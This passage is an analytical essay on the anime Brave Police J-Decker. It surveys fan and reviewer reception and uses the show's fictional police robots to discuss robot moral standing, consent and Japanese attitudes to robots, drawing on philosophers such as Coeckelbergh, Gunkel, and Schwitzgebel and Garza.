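TV Tropes lists the worth of non-humans as "one of the show's main themes". It describes the series as very idealistic but still aware of the darker side of sentient robots living among humans and working for them. Its evidence is mostly the discrimination against the robots, which is a good choice because their worth would not be in question if everybody loved them.

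Two unnamed reviewers on the anime site Binge Senpai focused more on character than on injustice. The first, writing in September 2021, gave the series seven out of ten and praised it for treating the robots as characters, when most robot shows use them to tell a story about people. The reviewer mentioned robots who fear that new models will make them useless, who lose their memories, or who refuse an upgrade because they want to improve their skills naturally, but found the message about being human "nothing deep at all". The second, writing in March 2025, gave the series ten out of ten and saw the bonds between humans and machines as its core, but noted that Gunmax and Duke get less attention as the cast grows.

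The 2021 reviewer may be underrating the show. A robot who turns down an upgrade is claiming a say over his own body, which Azuma would deny him. Children can understand why he might object without knowing any theory of autonomy. The refusal probably comes in episode 35, "Brave Police Power-Up Plan", judging by its title.

The closest thing to criticism is a post on the fan blog Ogiue Maniax. *The Roles of “Characters” in Mecha Anime* proposes that the hero of a giant robot story reflects something fundamental about the story's world, and that the robot reflects the hero's connection to that world. It treats *J-Decker* as an unusually obvious example, because Yuta's friendship teaches Deckerd emotion, justice and humanity.

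This theory works best for robots with pilots. In *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, another of the blog's examples, a boy who fears other people pilots a machine that contains his dead mother's soul, so the machine directly reflects his troubles. Deckerd is harder to read as a symbol of someone else because he has troubles of his own. The blog allows for exceptions, and *J-Decker* should be one of them. If Deckerd mainly stood for Yuta's kindness, there would be little reason to ask what the police owe Deckerd.

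The blog Ogiue Maniax is more persuasive about Saejima. In a recap episode about halfway through the series, photographs on his wall show that he once piloted a police robot. The blogger had taken him for an eccentric old man with a taste for drama, and concluded from the photographs that his passion came from experience. One could add that the robot he piloted was a more primitive machine that went where he steered it, while the robots he now commands can disagree with him. Loving a robot he steered is good preparation for admiring the ones he commands, but it doesn't teach anyone to ask for a robot's consent.

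Evidence about the wider audience is thin. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Brave Police J-Decker*, a page of contributors' subjective reactions ("your mileage may vary"), mentions a Japanese magazine poll with nearly twice as many female fans as male, but gives neither the magazine nor a date. It also calls the show popular in Korea, where it ran as *K-Cops*, and links that popularity to its inclusion in Super Robot Wars 30. The game's producer, Terada, credited feedback from South-East Asia, so someone may have confused the regions, or both audiences may have helped. The page reports more overlap with Transformers fans than for any other Brave series, probably because *J-Decker* spends more time on the robots as characters. Some fans dislike Regina.

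### Robots in love

Fans have also noticed that women fall for the robots. Ayako Kimizuka, a journalist and photographer, is close to Dumpson, and the defence officer Seia Onoue is close to McCrane. According to TV Tropes, the robots return the women's feelings and each woman kisses her robot, though Ayako's kiss happens only in Deckerd's dream in episode 40 and Seia's happens while a spirit possesses her.

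The two kisses are different kinds of evidence. The dream shows what Deckerd imagines about Ayako and Dumpson, but nothing certain about Ayako. The spirit, Inti, feeds on people's existing desires and makes people act on them. For example, it makes Drill Boy play football on duty, and he really does like football. Seia's feelings for McCrane are therefore probably real too, even though she didn't choose to show them that way.

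TV Tropes suggests that the women are attracted to personalities rather than to machines in general. That seems right, and it supports counting the robots as persons, since Ayako and Seia respond to the differences between Dumpson and McCrane. The writers let a woman love a robot, but they were careful to put both kisses where nobody had to live with the consequences. Perhaps that was as far as a programme for small children could go in 1994.

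The other members of the Build Team do worse. Power Joe has a girlfriend in episode 34, which TV Tropes calls very sad apart from its jokes. When he announces her, Drill Boy asks which kindergarten she comes from this time. Drill Boy befriends Fay, a biomechanical being with a number on her collarbone. A mad scientist created her, and invisible nature spirits later adopt her. She isn't a police officer, so the writers' sympathy for artificial beings evidently didn't depend on their usefulness.

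### Does a friend give a robot his standing?

Yuta is kind to Deckerd without first checking whether he deserves it, and the evidence that Deckerd has a mind comes later. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have defended a similar order. Neither was writing about *J-Decker*, and the fans quoted here don't mention them, but the comparison is a useful test.

Coeckelbergh, in *Robot Rights? Towards a Social-Relational Justification of Moral Consideration* (2010), argued against making moral consideration depend on a property inside the robot, such as consciousness, which we have no sure way to detect. He proposed that we look instead at how robots appear to us and at our social relations with them. Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have to respond to another being before we know what it is. On this view, Yuta didn't need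 Todo's engineers to confirm that a robot had a heart before he responded to it.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. An artificial mind could exist that had no such difference from us, and it would deserve the same consideration. They thought only psychological and social differences could be relevant, so having a metal body or being built in a police basement would not count against a robot.

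Deckerd's friendship with Yuta helps give him moral standing by changing what he can do and feel, but his standing doesn't depend on the friendship continuing. Talking to a baby similarly helps it learn to speak, yet a child who can speak doesn't depend on her parents for her worth. If Yuta moved away and forgot him, Deckerd would still be able to suffer. *J-Decker* therefore fits Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's relational view of moral standing less well than it at first appears to, even though everything good about Deckerd seems to start with a friend.

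The four British robots appear only briefly before they destroy each other, and only the rare manga gives them much character. Few people in the story know them, so if moral standing came from relationships alone, their deaths would matter less than Deckerd's. The TV Tropes contributors' annoyance at Regina's picnic makes most sense if the four mattered whether or not anyone missed them.

Coeckelbergh could answer that Regina and Duke watched in horror, and that this response is itself a relation. Viewers respond too. But if a stranger's brief horror is enough, nearly any robot will qualify. People also feel sorry for broken toys, so we would want to know which responses are mistaken. To find out, we would have to ask what is going on inside the robot, which is the question Coeckelbergh hoped to avoid.

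He and Gunkel are more convincing about how people discover a robot's moral status. The designers weren't looking for feelings in a robot, while Yuta had no theory that ruled them out. Friendship can help someone notice a robot's moral status, even if it doesn't create it. A police force that let only sceptics near its robots would probably keep missing it.

### Does willing service make it fair?

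Another possible defence of Azuma is that the robots want to protect people, so perhaps letting them do it doesn't wrong them. Shadow-Maru appears to agree.

Schwitzgebel and Garza distrust agreement of this kind. Their 2015 paper takes an example from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which breeders have produced a cow that wants to be eaten and can say so. The cow's consent doesn't reassure us, because the people who wanted the meat arranged it. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they worried about the temptation to build minds that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. They proposed that any artificial mind deserving the same consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might selfishly impose.

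The Brave Police show a fair amount of self-respect. They resent Azuma's opinion of them, and at least one refuses an upgrade. Unlike Douglas Adams's cow, which wants to be eaten, they aren't cheerful about dying. Deckerd's apparent death in episode 25 devastates everyone who knows him, and Kagero deserts when he learns what the police intend for him.

The robots also have more freedom than Shadow-Maru's speech implies. Gunmax at first refuses his boss, Duke rejects part of what his designer taught him, Shadow-Maru lets his fugitive brother go, and Power Joe quarrels with Drill Boy. Makers who wanted only obedience would consider most of this behavior faulty. Humans take risks for the robots too, as when Yuta nearly gives his life for one who can't stand him.

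The robots can refuse an order more easily than they can leave the job. Kagero is the only one who tries to leave, and the police assign his brother's future colleagues to catch him. A human officer may also promise to die for the public if necessary, but she applied for the job, draws a salary and can resign, whereas Deckerd's makers chose his career before he could talk. In TV Tropes' account, even Shadow-Maru, who joins after seeing the worst of the police, is offered no other life.

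The robots' willingness counts for something, because they are plainly capable of being unwilling. But it doesn't make the arrangement fair. The police would have to let a robot refuse the job entirely and still keep his memories and body, and Kagero's case suggests that they wouldn't.

### A special Japanese warmth?

The show's Japanese origin might explain this friendliness. A familiar claim is that the Japanese welcome robots, either because of the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits or because generations grew up with the robot boy Astro Boy. *J-Decker*'s writers may have partly believed this, since their robot with a heart comes from a Tokyo police laboratory and the scientist who wants a robot without emotions comes from England.

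In *Human Rights vs. Robot Rights* (2014), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson described how the city of Nanto gave Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, its own household register in 2010, with its inventor as the father. These registers are for Japanese citizens, and foreign residents can't have their own, including people from Korean families who have lived in Japan for generations. Robertson also cited surveys in which Japanese people were more comfortable with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. Apparent generosity to machines may therefore be partly a preference for helpers who aren't foreign.

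Japanese warmth toward robots is itself uncertain. In *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes across several countries and found the Japanese participants less positive than the Americans. The show's Japanese characters also differ in their attitudes. Azuma is Japanese, like Yuta, but lacks his warmth toward the robots, and most of the people in Nanamagari City who call the robots machines are presumably Japanese too.

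Robertson's point about foreigners also applies to the show in a small way. Yuta's family has an Indian neighbour, and TV Tropes reports that fans object to him, mostly because of his extremely stereotypical appearance. The writers put much less care into him than into the eight robots, who have distinct personalities developed over 48 episodes.
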